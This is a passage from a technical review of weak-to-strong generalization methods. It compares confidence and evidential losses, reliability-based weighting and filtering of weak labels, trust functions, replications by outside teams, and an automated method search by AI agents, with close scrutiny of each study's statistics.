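The main classification test used SciQ, recast as a balanced task in which the model judges whether a proposed answer is correct. Five small models with accuracies between 0.685 and 0.731 supervised Qwen-7B, whose ceiling accuracy was 0.898. Cui and colleagues trained each student for two epochs and averaged the results over three seeds.

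With five supervisors and no self-target, accuracy was 0.832 for the simple average and 0.831 for the evidential loss. Adding the self-target raised these to 0.853 and 0.866. The simple average with a self-target is in effect the original confidence loss trained on pooled labels, so the evidential loss with a self-target was 1.3 points more accurate than that baseline.

The difference amounts to 13 answers on a test set of 1,000 questions. Both standard deviations are 0.006, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.005, and the difference is just short of significant at the 5% level in an unpaired t-test. But the evidential version scored higher with every seed, and its lead was 1.9 points with three supervisors.

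Results were similar on CosmosQA, a second dataset whose questions require common sense about a short text. The three supervisors were right only about 65% of the time, compared with a ceiling of 0.847. Without the self-target, the simple average and the evidential loss again nearly tied, at 0.691 and 0.694. With the self-target, the evidential loss reached 0.760, while the simple average scored no higher than 0.731, the score of the best student with a single supervisor. The evidential loss therefore led by at least 2.9 points.

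The experiments also included FlyingSquid, a method that estimates each supervisor's accuracy from patterns of agreement among the supervisors, without correct labels, and then combines their labels into one soft label. With five supervisors and the self-target, it scored 0.855 on SciQ, almost the same as the simple average, and 0.706 on CosmosQA, well below the evidential loss. Better pooling of the labels is therefore unlikely to explain the evidential loss's results.

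### Slot filling

In the other task, slot filling, the student must generate text that gives the details it finds in a transcribed command. The score, SLU-F1, gives partial credit for near matches. The student was Llama-2-7B, with a ceiling of 0.748, and the supervisors scored between 0.651 and 0.680.

Soft labels are harder to make for generated text because different models split words into different pieces, called tokens. Cui and colleagues multiply the supervisor's probabilities for a word's tokens to get a probability for the whole word. They then divide this probability among the student's own tokens for that word, giving more to the tokens where the student is more confident. They spread the remaining probability over the rest of the vocabulary in proportion to the student's current predictions.

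The weak label thus already contains a soft self-target, even in runs nominally without one. This self-target appears to help. Evidential students scored 0.656 with hard labels, 0.704 with a probability for the target token only, and 0.721 when the label also included the student's distribution over the other tokens.

Adding the hardened self-target to this lowered the simple average's score from 0.716 to 0.694 with five supervisors and from 0.711 to 0.694 with three. The evidential loss's score barely changed, rising from 0.718 to 0.721 with five supervisors and from 0.712 to 0.714 with three.

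With five supervisors, the evidential version leads by 2.7 points when both methods use the self-target. When each method uses its better setting, the lead is only half a point, about half of its standard error. The evidential loss kept the self-target from doing harm, but leaving the self-target out would have worked nearly as well. Still, someone without correct labels would not know which setting to choose, so a loss that is safe with either has some practical value.

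The evidential loss was also harder to use because the many possible tokens in the vocabulary made its regulariser very large. Cui and colleagues had to add a coefficient to balance it and limit extreme values. The simple average doesn't need this adjustment.

Results with one supervisor are too noisy to show whether the self-target helps in slot filling. It lowered the student's score by 0.6 to 1.4 points with four of the five supervisors. With the fifth, OPT-1.3B, it raised PGR from −0.07 to 0.37, but the −0.07 has a standard deviation of 0.72. Two runs without the self-target scoring 0.694 and one failed run scoring 0.592 would produce the reported average and spread. The average with the self-target was 0.696, so in that case almost all of the improvement in PGR would come from one bad run.

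### Separating the supervisors from the loss

The evidential method differs from training a student on one supervisor both in using several supervisors and in using a different loss. To separate these effects, the table starts with the average score of students trained on each supervisor alone, then shows how many points the simple average of the labels added and how many more the evidential loss added.

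| Task and supervisors | Self-target | Average with one supervisor | Gain from pooling | Further gain from evidential loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, three | No | 0.797 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| SciQ, five | No | 0.809 | 2.3 | −0.1 |
| CosmosQA, three | No | 0.675 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Slot filling, three | No | 0.683 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Slot filling, five | No | 0.681 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| SciQ, three | Yes | 0.821 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
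| SciQ, five | Yes | 0.829 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Slot filling, three | Yes | 0.687 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Slot filling, five | Yes | 0.680 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

Without the self-target, pooling produced nearly all of the gain and the evidential loss never added more than 0.3 points, compared with 1.3 to 2.7 points with the self-target. We would expect this if the regulariser mainly protects the student from its own hardened predictions.

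Nobody has tested that explanation directly. The simplest control would be to add a comparable confidence penalty to the original loss, without a Dirichlet distribution. Another would be to train with the evidential loss on a single supervisor's labels. The loss depends only on the average weak label, so the formula doesn't require several supervisors, and the benefit might be available without training more of them.

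The five supervisors had equal weights in classification, but in slot filling the weights were 0.3 for OPT-1.3B and BLOOM-1B1, 0.2 for Pythia-1.4B, and 0.1 for GPT2-Large and TinyLlama. Cui and colleagues say they based these weights on the performance of the weak models, yet BLOOM-1B1 had the lowest score of the five and Pythia-1.4B the highest. The weights follow the order of the PGRs that students reached with each supervisor and the self-target, which suggests that correct labels helped determine them. The simple average used the same weights, so this shouldn't favour either loss much, but both results may be better than the method could achieve without correct labels. With equal weights, the evidential version scored 0.715 instead of 0.721.

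Cui and colleagues also tried weights that changed with each example, giving more influence to whichever supervisor was more confident in its output. This lowered the score to 0.687. They suggest that the extra weight was redundant because the soft labels already contained the same information about reliability. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not a loss of 3.4 points. Confidence may instead not be comparable between supervisors, so that an overconfident model gains influence on the examples it gets wrong.

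## Experiments that weight or filter weak labels by estimated reliability

In the evidential experiments, giving more influence to the more confident supervisor made the student worse. But a supervisor's stated confidence is only one sign of whether its label is right. Researchers have also checked whether it gives the same answer when the question changes form, whether other labellers agree with it, and its internal activations when it answers. They use these signs to weight each label by reliability or to discard doubtful labels, usually without a self-target. None of the studies in this section used the original confidence loss as a baseline, so although they can show that judging the labels helps, they can't show whether it helps more than a confidence term would.

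### Weighting by answer frequency

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, estimate reliability from repetition. (They are a separate team from the developers of AdaptConf.) They put each question to the supervisor several times, with the answer options in a different order each time. For open-ended questions, GPT-4o rewrites the wording instead. If p_k is the share of the replies that give answer k, that answer's reliability score is

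S_k = exp(p_k / T) / Σ_j exp(p_j / T)

The sum runs over the distinct answers, and the temperature T is 0.2. The student trains on every reply, and the loss multiplies each reply's cross-entropy by its score.

Suppose the supervisor answers a question five times and says "10%" twice, "5%" twice and "2%" once. These answers have shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and scores of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The question's total weight is the average score of its five replies. The table compares this split with other possible splits.

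| Split of five replies | Scores | Total weight of the question | Share of that weight on the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4–1 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.77 | 99% |
| 3–2 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.55 | 80% |
| 2–2–1 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 0.37 | 46% (two answers tie) |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 0.20 each | 0.20 | 20% (all tie) |

The score therefore reduces the influence of questions the supervisor answers inconsistently, as a reliability weight should. It also sharpens the label, turning a 4–1 split into a target of 99% to 1%. Neither effect helps when the supervisor makes the same mistake every time, because a unanimous wrong answer gets full weight.

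Guo and Yang also tested filtering by keeping only the half of the questions with the lowest entropy, a measure of how evenly the replies were divided. On all four datasets, the supervisor's accuracy fell steadily as entropy rose, so consistency among replies is some evidence that they are correct.

The experiments covered four pairs of models, such as Llama2-7B supervising Llama2-13B, trained on tests of common sense (HellaSwag), academic knowledge (MMLU), moral judgement (ETHICS) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The only weakly supervised baseline was a student trained without weighting on one reply per question. The new methods use every reply, which gives them more training data than that baseline, so the experiments also included versions cut to the baseline's amount of data. The table gives the average gain over the baseline across the four pairs, in accuracy points.

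| Method | HellaSwag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-weighting, all replies | 3.0 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 1.3 |
| Re-weighting, original amount of data | −0.3 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Filtering, all retained replies | 3.6 | 1.2 | 14.3 | 0.7 |
| Filtering, original amount of data | 1.4 | 0.8 | 14.6 | 0.6 |

Re-weighting beat the baseline in 14 of the 16 settings when using all replies and in 13 when using the original amount of data. The largest gains came on ETHICS, where re-weighting mostly closed the gap between students and their supervisors. Unweighted students scored 6 to 23 points below their supervisors, while re-weighted students scored between 5 points below and 2 points above.

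Simple filtering did at least as well as re-weighting. With all replies, filtering was more accurate in 10 settings, less accurate in 5 and tied in 1. With the original amount of data, filtering was more accurate on ETHICS in every pair, by 5 to 10 points, while re-weighting was more accurate on MMLU in every pair, by 0.3 to 3.9 points. The paper reports one accuracy per setting with no measure of spread, so the smaller differences may be noise.

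Both methods train on reordered or reworded questions, which could improve a student even without reliability scores. Neither was compared with training on all the replies with equal weights, which would have separated this benefit from that of the scores.

### Filtering, then relabelling the discarded questions

Filtering can harm the student even when it makes the labels more accurate. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) sampled ten worked solutions per mathematics question from the supervisor and took the most common answer as the label. They kept a question only if that answer's share of the ten passed a threshold. Stricter thresholds gave more accurate labels, but the student improved only up to a point and then got worse.

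The strict filter had disproportionately removed hard questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 at the strictest setting. The share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

The method therefore has a second stage. After training on the filtered labels, the student answers the discarded questions several times, and a second filter keeps the answers it gives consistently. A fresh copy of the strong model then trains on both the filtered labels and these answers. The table shows accuracy in percent, with PGR in brackets. The supervisors were the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, and the students were Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 67B.

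| Student and dataset | Plain training | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 75.2 (0.07) | 80.3 (0.99) | 81.5 (1.21) |
| Llama 3, MATH | 27.2 (0.36) | 34.4 (1.13) | 35.2 (1.21) |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 62.4 (0.51) | 71.1 (0.83) | 72.9 (0.90) |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 16.8 (0.66) | 21.2 (1.20) | 21.8 (1.27) |

Most of the gain came from the first filter. The second-stage results are the best of several thresholds, and the main MATH test has only 500 questions, so a score near 21% has a standard error of 1.8 points. A larger test of the DeepSeek students on 5,000 MATH questions is more convincing. The second stage improved on the first in 9 of 10 threshold combinations, and the average improvement across all ten was 1.6 points. The highest PGR in this larger test was 1.11.

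One possible reason for the PGRs above 1 is that the student also learns from the reasoning behind each answer, and the supervisor's solutions may have been better training text than the dataset's. The reasoning certainly mattered on GSM8K, where a student trained on only the supervisor's final answers scored 13.6%, a point below the supervisor.

The second stage is closely related to a confidence loss, because it uses the student's own answers as labels. In the general formula, β(x) is 0 where the supervisor is consistent and 1 where only the student is. If neither is consistent, r(x) is 0 and the question contributes nothing to the loss. Unlike the self-target in the original loss, these labels stay fixed while the final student trains, so that student can't reinforce guesses it makes along the way.

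Relabelling helped only with the second filter. Shi and colleagues compared Llama 3 students on GSM8K with and without it, starting from four first-stage thresholds. Relabelling raised scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points with the filter. Without it, scores stayed the same at one threshold and fell by 0.5 to 1.2 points at the other three. The filtered figures appear to be the best of several settings, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Even so, the result supports the central idea behind per-example weights, that a student should learn from its own answers only where it is confident. Shi and colleagues compared their method only with plain training on the weak labels, so it is unknown whether two rounds of filtering beat a single run with the original confidence loss.

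### Agreement among labellers and among neighbours

Asking one supervisor the same question repeatedly shows how consistent it is. With several labellers, their agreement is another signal of reliability, and AI agents searching for training methods later found weights based on agreement too. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) combines agreement on a label with agreement on similar examples.

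They train a process reward model, which scores each step in a chain of reasoning instead of only the final answer. The questions are about biology, such as whether switching off one gene in a given cell type changes the activity of another. Six automatic labellers mark each step as right or wrong. Three are the same large model, Qwen3-32B, with different prompts. The other three are smaller models that continue the reasoning from that step eight times and count how often they reach the correct final answer. A majority vote gives the label.

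The first signal, self-consensus, is 1 minus the variance of the six votes. It is 1 when the votes are unanimous, 0.86 when one differs and 0.75 when they split evenly. The second, neighbourhood consensus, is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps elsewhere in the data. A version for biology also requires the neighbours to involve similar genes. Neighbourhood consensus measures whether the labellers agreed on each nearby step, so it can be high even if half of those steps were unanimously judged right and half unanimously judged wrong.

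Thresholds on the two signals divide the steps into four groups. Training either includes or masks out each group, so every weight is 0 or 1. The accompanying theorem instead uses soft reliability weights to bound the student's error on the true step labels. It assumes that each weight is a calibrated probability that the majority label is correct. If the weights are miscalibrated, the bound loosens in proportion to their average error.

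Self-consensus would need adjustment before it could serve as such a weight, because an even split scores 0.75 even though the label's accuracy is then close to chance. Three of the six votes also come from the same model, so unanimity may partly reflect shared mistakes. Chan and colleagues leave calibrated soft weights to future work, so their experiments don't test the weighting that the theorem describes.

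To test a reward model, they had another model write eight answers to each question and used the reward model to pick one. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall, on a type of cell absent from the reward model's training data. Training on all 351,000 reasoning chains with no masking gave an F1 of 64.0%. Training only on steps where both signals were high used about 62% of the step labels and gave about the same score. A subset of 100,000 chains reached about 64.5%, but they chose it to balance the four groups, which meant deliberately including unreliable steps. When a different model wrote the answers, the 100,000-chain versions averaged 1.3 points below the full set across the four cell types. Selection here mainly reduced the size of the training set.

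In a transfer test on disease-related genetic variants, the results depended on how gene similarity was measured. With one measure, the reward model trained only on steps where both signals were low unexpectedly did better, picking the right answer 85.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the model trained only on steps where both were high. With another measure, the low-signal model scored 80.3% and the high-signal model 82.4%. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test of 290 questions, which would make these differences 18 and 6 questions. Chan and colleagues suggest that the low-signal steps include some that are wrongly labeled and others that are only hard. This explanation is consistent with what Shi and colleagues found about hard mathematics questions.

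The study is also only loosely a case of weak-to-strong learning, because the student has 4 billion parameters, an eighth as many as the judge, and the labellers knew the correct final answer to every training question. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 4-billion-parameter one barely changed the average F1 across the four cell types (68.6%, compared with 68.5%). The baselines were other reward models, a single label source, direct fine-tuning and the judge itself.

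### Trust functions

The methods so far estimate a supervisor's reliability from its outputs. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead use the supervisor's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. They train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict the probability that an answer is correct from the last layer's state at the answer's final token. They train it on a source dataset with correct labels, then use it to score weak labels on a target dataset. The student trains on the top-scoring labels. The score could also weight the loss, but the experiments use it only for filtering.

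The choice of layer and token position matters a great deal. On chess puzzles, the hidden state from the last layer at the end of the answer gave an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing gives 0.5.) The first layer gave 0.77, and the state at the end of the question, before the supervisor had answered, gave 0.74.

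In the main test on general knowledge, the trust function was trained on MMLU and then scored weak labels for five other multiple-choice datasets. The table shows the results with OLMo2-1B supervising OLMo2-13B. The second column gives the trust function's AUC, and the others give the student's percent accuracy after training on each kind of training set.

| Target dataset | AUC | Random weak labels | Labels the supervisor was most confident in | Labels chosen by trust function | Correct labels |
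|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 1.000 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.998 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 91.9 | 92.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.996 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 73.0 |
| SciQ | 0.781 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 92.5 | 90.7 |
| SocialIQA | 0.689 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 70.3 |
| Average | 0.893 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

On average, the trust function scored 6.2 points higher than random selection and 0.3 points lower than correct labels, a small but statistically significant gap (p = 0.026). There is little room to distinguish these methods by PGR, because the untrained student already has a PGR of 0.81. The supervisor's accuracy was 43.1%, while the 13B student scored 73.8% before any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained student. By that measure, random selection recovered 12% of the possible improvement and the trust function 96%.

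Four-fifths of the gain over random selection came from OpenBookQA. The supervisor was right on only about a third of the OpenBookQA questions, and training on random weak labels made the student 11 points worse than no training. Yet the trust function separated right labels from wrong ones perfectly, which is suspiciously good for a network whose input is the states of a model that performs so poorly on the subject.

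Overlap between the datasets is a likely explanation. MMLU's training set contains about 100,000 questions taken from other multiple-choice datasets, including OpenBookQA and ARC. If Uzunoğlu and colleagues used that set unchanged, the trust function had already been trained on whether the supervisor's answers were correct for many of the questions it later scored. Its AUC was almost exactly 1 on OpenBookQA and both parts of ARC, and much lower on SciQ and SocialIQA, which are not among MMLU's sources. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that the trust function did better on average when trained on MMLU than when trained on each target dataset and tested on held-out questions. They attribute this to the larger training set, but overlap would have the same effect.

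SciQ and SocialIQA are therefore the better test. Averaged over these two datasets and all eight students, the trust function beat random selection by 1.3 points. It beat a simpler filter, based on the supervisor's confidence when given five solved examples, by only 0.2 points.

The chess experiments avoid this problem because the trust function was trained on puzzles that were not in the student's training or test sets. With Qwen3-0.6B supervising Qwen3-14B, the student solved 38.1% of puzzles after training on random weak labels, 44.1% after training on weak labels filtered by the trust function, and 39.9% after training on correct labels. With OLMo2-1B supervising OLMo2-13B, the corresponding figures were 38.3%, 41.5% and 54.5%, so filtering closed only about a fifth of the gap between random weak labels and correct labels.

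Filtered weak labels beat correct ones mainly because of which puzzles the student trained on, since the correct-label baseline used an unfiltered selection. When the team kept the Qwen puzzles that the trust function had selected but replaced every label with the correct one, the 14B student scored 43.6%, about the same as before. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but the student scored only 35.9% when trained on random puzzles of matching difficulty, so easiness doesn't fully explain the improvement.

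On competition mathematics, the trust function beat random selection by 0.6 to 2.4 points in four pairs of Qwen models. In a fifth test, the much smaller Gemma3-1B supervised Llama 3.1-8B. Training on randomly selected weak labels lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 43.0%, while training on those selected by the trust function raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from correct labels.

### The cost in correct labels

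A trust function needs labelled source data, and on chess its AUC rose as the data grew, from 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The main chess experiments appear to have used 50,000, the same number as in the student's training set. That many correct labels could instead be used to train the student directly. This would have worked far better for OLMo2-13B (54.5% instead of 41.5%), but for Qwen3-14B, using them to train the trust function worked better.

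Using source labels is easier to justify when they come from a different dataset, but the task format has to stay the same. A trust function trained on chess had an AUC of 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing. One trained on MMLU had an AUC of 0.92, though any overlap between MMLU and the test questions would inflate that figure.

The general-knowledge tests also used the correct labels to decide how many examples to keep. For each target dataset, every selection method kept as many examples as there were correct weak labels, up to 2,000. This size suits an accurate filter, which can in principle select only correct labels. The random baseline had to discard the remaining weak labels, so it differs from the baseline other studies use, which is plain training on all available labels.

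Uzunoğlu and colleagues set the threshold more realistically, using a small labelled sample from the target task. They calculate a cautious upper estimate of the share of wrong labels above each possible threshold, then choose the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate under 10%. On chess, this used 3,000 labelled puzzles and kept 16% of the weak labels. The formal guarantee holds for a threshold fixed in advance. When they corrected for trying 3,000 thresholds, none met the target, although the actual error rate stayed below 10%.

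They describe their method as complementary to changes in the training loss, because it filters labels before training. A student could train on the trusted labels with the original confidence loss, but they did not test this combination or use that loss as a baseline.

### Whether accuracy is the right weight

All of these methods estimate how likely a label is to be correct. But Burns and colleagues found that a student learns some errors more readily than others. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) work out what this implies for choosing among several supervisors.

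When a student learns a linear function of fixed features with squared error, the supervisor's error in the simplest case divides into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. The student inherits all of the first part and none of the second. Two sets of supervisors with the same average squared error can therefore produce students with different errors.

Suppose supervisor X has a squared error of 10, of which the student can represent only 1, and supervisor Y has a squared error of 4, all of which the student can represent. X is the better teacher even though Y is more accurate. If their errors are uncorrelated, the most accurate average of their predictions gives X a weight of 0.29, but the average that is best for training the student gives X a weight of 0.80. The first weighting adds 2.12 to the student's squared error, and the second adds 0.80. Li and Cai prove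 that the ratio of the first increase to the second can be arbitrarily large.

A supervisor's value also can't be determined from unlabelled data alone. Li and Cai construct two cases with identical inputs, supervisor predictions and resulting students, but different true answers. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one case and the reverse in the other, and it is impossible to tell which case applies from the agreement between supervisors.

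Their evidence for how often this matters comes only from simulations. In a constructed group of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. The theory does not cover cross-entropy, full fine-tuning, or the original confidence loss, whose hardened self-target makes the student's predictions a nonlinear function of the weak labels.

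The argument is about whole supervisors, but the experiments on individual labels also support it. Shi and colleagues' strictest filters produced the most accurate labels but worse students, and correcting the labels on the selected chess puzzles did not improve the Qwen student. In both cases, the choice of examples affected the student in ways that label accuracy did not measure.

Measuring the value of weak labels directly requires some correct labels from the target task. Li and Cai show that, for choosing weights among supervisors, the number of correct labels needed grows with the number of supervisors, not with the size of the student's representation. With five supervisors, there are at most four unknown quantities to estimate. Weighting individual labels is harder because there can be as many weights as training examples. Their result also assumes that every supervisor's labels go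 through the same training procedure, which isn't true if a filter keeps different examples for different supervisors.

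## Comparisons by outside teams and by automated search

Most results so far come from the people who proposed the method being tested. EleutherAI instead tested a range of changes to weak-to-strong training in openly available models and found that most did not help.

### Four losses on 21 datasets

A Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised Llama 3 8B on 25 language datasets. The supervisor, student and ceiling all ranked the answers almost perfectly on four of these, leaving 21 that could show differences between the losses. The team trained each student for up to three epochs and kept the version that best matched held-out weak labels, without using correct labels to choose it.

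The four losses were plain cross-entropy, the original confidence loss with α = 0.5, the version that replaces the hardened self-target with an entropy term, and a confidence window. The window uses plain cross-entropy but skips examples where the student is confident, meaning |p − ½| > t, where p is the student's probability for class A. EleutherAI set t to the median confidence of the weak labels.

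If t is 0.3, the student trains only on examples where p is between 0.2 and 0.8. In the running example, p is 0.9 and the weak label is 0.3, so the gradient drops from 0.60 to zero. The student keeps its answer unless training on other examples brings p back inside the window. If p were 0.55 instead, the gradient would stay at its full 0.25. The window is an on-off version of the factor p(1 − p) in the reversed losses. It has the same weakness as any rule that relies on the student's confidence, because an example can no longer correct the student once the student is confidently wrong about it.

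The original loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but EleutherAI judged the evidence weak because one-sided tests gave p = 0.135 (paired t-test) and p = 0.079 (Wilcoxon signed-rank test). Neither the entropy term nor the confidence window was convincingly better than plain cross-entropy.

Sixteen wins out of 21 is stronger evidence than that under a sign test, which uses only the number of wins. If each loss were equally likely to win on each dataset, the probability of 16 or more wins would be 0.013.

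The three tests disagree because they give different weight to the size of each difference. The t-test uses the actual sizes, and its p-value implies that the mean advantage was only about a quarter of the standard deviation across datasets. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences from 1 (smallest) to 21 (largest), and its p-value of 0.079 means that the ranks of the datasets where the original loss did worse add up to about 75. If there were five such datasets, their average rank was 15, compared with about 10 for the 16 wins. The differences thus tended to be larger when the original loss did worse than when it did better, and the sign test ignores their size.

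For someone about to train on a new dataset, the average effect matters more than the number of wins, so the two weaker results are more relevant. The sign test's p-value also overstates the evidence. The test assumes that the datasets are independent, but SciQ appears twice, with and without its supporting text. Anyone who picks the sign test after seeing the 16 wins has also chosen the most favourable of three tests.

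The original experiments also give reason to expect a small effect here. Llama 3 8B has 16 times as many parameters as its supervisor. EleutherAI assumed that training compute grows with the square of model size, used this to match the pair to the original results, and found that the confidence term had made little difference for comparable pairs. The test doesn't show what the loss does when the gap is far larger.

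### Filtering and relabelling against the original loss

EleutherAI used the confidence term by default in its other experiments, so its filtering experiments seem to be a rare comparison of filtering with the original loss. The team trained probes to predict the weak labels from activations halfway through Llama 3, dropped the 10% of examples where the probe's prediction differed most from the weak label, and trained the student on the rest. On seven datasets, one of the filtering methods removed more than 10%. The filtered students occasionally did better on single datasets but were worse overall.

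In another experiment, the trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of Llama 3 learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. Shi and colleagues got the same result on mathematics questions when they relabelled without a second filter. Relabelling everything treats the student's guesses the same as its confident answers, which is also the problem with the original loss.

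### Both confidence losses under distribution shift

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* proposes RAVEN, a method for cases where the supervisor labels data unlike its training data. Its baselines include the original loss, AdaptConf and the evidential loss. In one of its experiments, on ImageNet without a distribution shift, the original loss beat AdaptConf by 0.38 points.

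The table gives accuracy in percent for the other main settings. The image students were DINO ViT-B/8 networks supervised by AlexNet, and the results are averages over ten runs. In the first three rows, the supervisor had trained on data from other camera locations, hospitals or years. Llama-3.2-1B supervised Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2.5-0.5B supervised all the other text students. The medical supervisor had trained on Indian exam questions and labelled American ones.

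| Task and student | Supervisor | Plain training | Original loss | AdaptConf | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | 43.83 | 46.82 | 47.97 | 47.92 | 94.76 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 66.90 | 67.83 | 68.90 | 67.85 | 97.93 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 26.18 | 25.68 | 24.75 | 25.57 | 59.72 |
| Amazon reviews, shifted, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.17 | 68.60 | 68.19 | 67.88 | 72.15 |
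| Amazon reviews, shifted, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.34 | 67.69 | 67.12 | 67.26 | 70.78 |
| Amazon reviews, shifted, Qwen2.5-14B | 66.34 | 70.97 | 70.82 | 70.20 | 75.66 |
| Medical exams, shifted, Meditron-7B | 25.70 | 26.00 | 26.30 | 25.70 | 27.60 |
| Medical exams, shifted, Meditron-70B | 25.70 | 27.57 | 27.54 | 27.26 | 36.37 |
| Amazon reviews, no shift, Llama-3.1-8B | 69.74 | 70.23 | 70.02 | 70.02 | 71.33 |
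| Amazon reviews, no shift, Qwen2.5-7B | 67.71 | 68.61 | 68.18 | 68.10 | 69.42 |

Counting ImageNet, the original loss scored higher than AdaptConf in eight of the 11 settings, lower in two and the same in one. Many of the differences are small. On the tissue slides, for example, a lead of 1.05 points is slightly less than its standard error, assuming the runs with each loss were independent.

On text, both losses did worse on average than plain training. AdaptConf scored lower in all seven settings, by an average of 0.46 points, and the original loss scored lower in six, by an average of 0.21 points over all seven. Even Meditron-70B, with 140 times as many parameters as its supervisor, gained nothing. That pair is a poor test of the confidence term, though, because the supervisor was right on 25.7% of questions, which is barely better than guessing if there are four options.

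In eight further pairs of models, the confidence losses again raised mean PGR on images but not on text. The team averaged PGR over its classification tasks for each pair. Over the four image pairs, the mean was 0.190 with plain training, 0.235 with the original loss and 0.226 with AdaptConf. Over the four text pairs, it was 0.151, 0.142 and 0.139, respectively. Of the two confidence losses, each had the higher PGR in four of the eight pairs.

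This set-up was fairer than most because the team used the original code and tuned both losses. But they chose the settings by the loss on a validation set, and the paper doesn't specify whether that set's labels were weak or correct. With weak labels, the search would favour students that copy their supervisor, so any tuning of α would lead to small values and bring the confidence losses closer to plain training. Correct labels would remove that bias but give every method information that is assumed to be missing in the weak-to-strong problem. The paper lists the search ranges for RAVEN's own settings but not for α or AdaptConf's temperature.

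Class imbalance may also have hurt the text results. Product reviews are usually skewed towards high ratings, and confidence losses had already produced negative results on very imbalanced classes in the original experiments.

### The evidential loss in a second team's hands

The evidential loss did much worse here than in its developers' tests. With the same three supervisors, a simple average of their labels gave 67.11% on ImageNet, while the evidential loss gave 49.98%, below the supervisors. It also scored below the simple average in all seven text settings. With Meditron-70B it reached 20.90%, lower than the supervisor and probably worse than guessing.

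Cui and colleagues, who proposed the loss, needed an extra coefficient to control its regulariser when there were many possible outputs. A similar problem could explain the result on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but not the failures on text tasks with few classes. The RAVEN team wrote its own implementation using earlier evidential-learning code, so the poor results may be due to that implementation as much as to the loss.

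The evidential loss did somewhat better when the supervisors were less alike. In the main tests, they differed only in their random seeds and training settings. When the team used three different image architectures instead, the evidential loss beat the simple average on all three shifted image datasets, by 0.5 to 1.4 points. The supervisors in the developers' tests had also come from different model families. These gains are slight evidence in the loss's favour, and they show that results from one kind of ensemble may not carry over to another.

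### Learned weights for supervisors and for examples

RAVEN learns a weight θ_i for each supervisor while it trains the student. The weights sum to 1, and the student's target is the weighted average of the supervisors' labels. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the loss equals Σ θ_i C_i, where C_i is the average cross-entropy between the student's predictions and supervisor i's labels. The gradient for θ_i is therefore C_i, so training shifts weight toward the supervisor whose labels already best match the student's predictions.

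If three supervisors start with equal weights and have C values of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, one step with a learning rate of 0.1, followed by rescaling, changes the weights to 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. When the student is still poor, this update favours whichever supervisor happens to match the student's first guesses. RAVEN therefore starts by training the student only on examples where all supervisors agree, with equal weights.

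On the three shifted image datasets, RAVEN averaged 51.97%, compared with 49.76% for equal weights throughout. When the team gave each example its own supervisor weights, the average fell to 50.11%, which they attribute to harder optimisation. It also likely fell because a weight for one example depends on a single prediction that may be wrong, while a shared weight reflects agreement over the whole dataset, where the student's individual mistakes partly cancel.

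This is a reason for caution about per-example losses in general, although RAVEN's weights set how much each supervisor counts and don't involve a self-target. A rule that varies by example needs evidence about each example, and the student's current prediction may not be enough.

The original loss also performed about as well as RAVEN when there was no distribution shift. On ImageNet it reached 68.26% with one supervisor, compared with 67.90% for RAVEN with three and 68.35% with seven. RAVEN did better when supervisors differed in how well they performed on unfamiliar data.

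### An automated search for better methods

Wen and colleagues used AI agents to search for better methods. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 separate workspaces, a shared forum, training tools and a server that returned the PGR of any predictions they submitted. Each agent started from a different broad suggestion, such as reweighting the training data (Anthropic, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026).

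The task was to judge which of two chatbot responses is better. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat was the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base the student. Two of the researchers tuned baselines by hand, and the best of these had a PGR of 0.23 on held-out data, compared with 0.97 for the agents' best method. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

The tuned baselines did not include the original confidence loss. They were training on all weak labels, training only on the confident ones, eliciting answers from the strong model without supervision, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor. The researchers also ran a prompting baseline. One chart caption credits its baseline to the original 2023 work, but this most likely refers to plain training on weak labels. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the released code, doesn't list a confidence loss among the baselines either.

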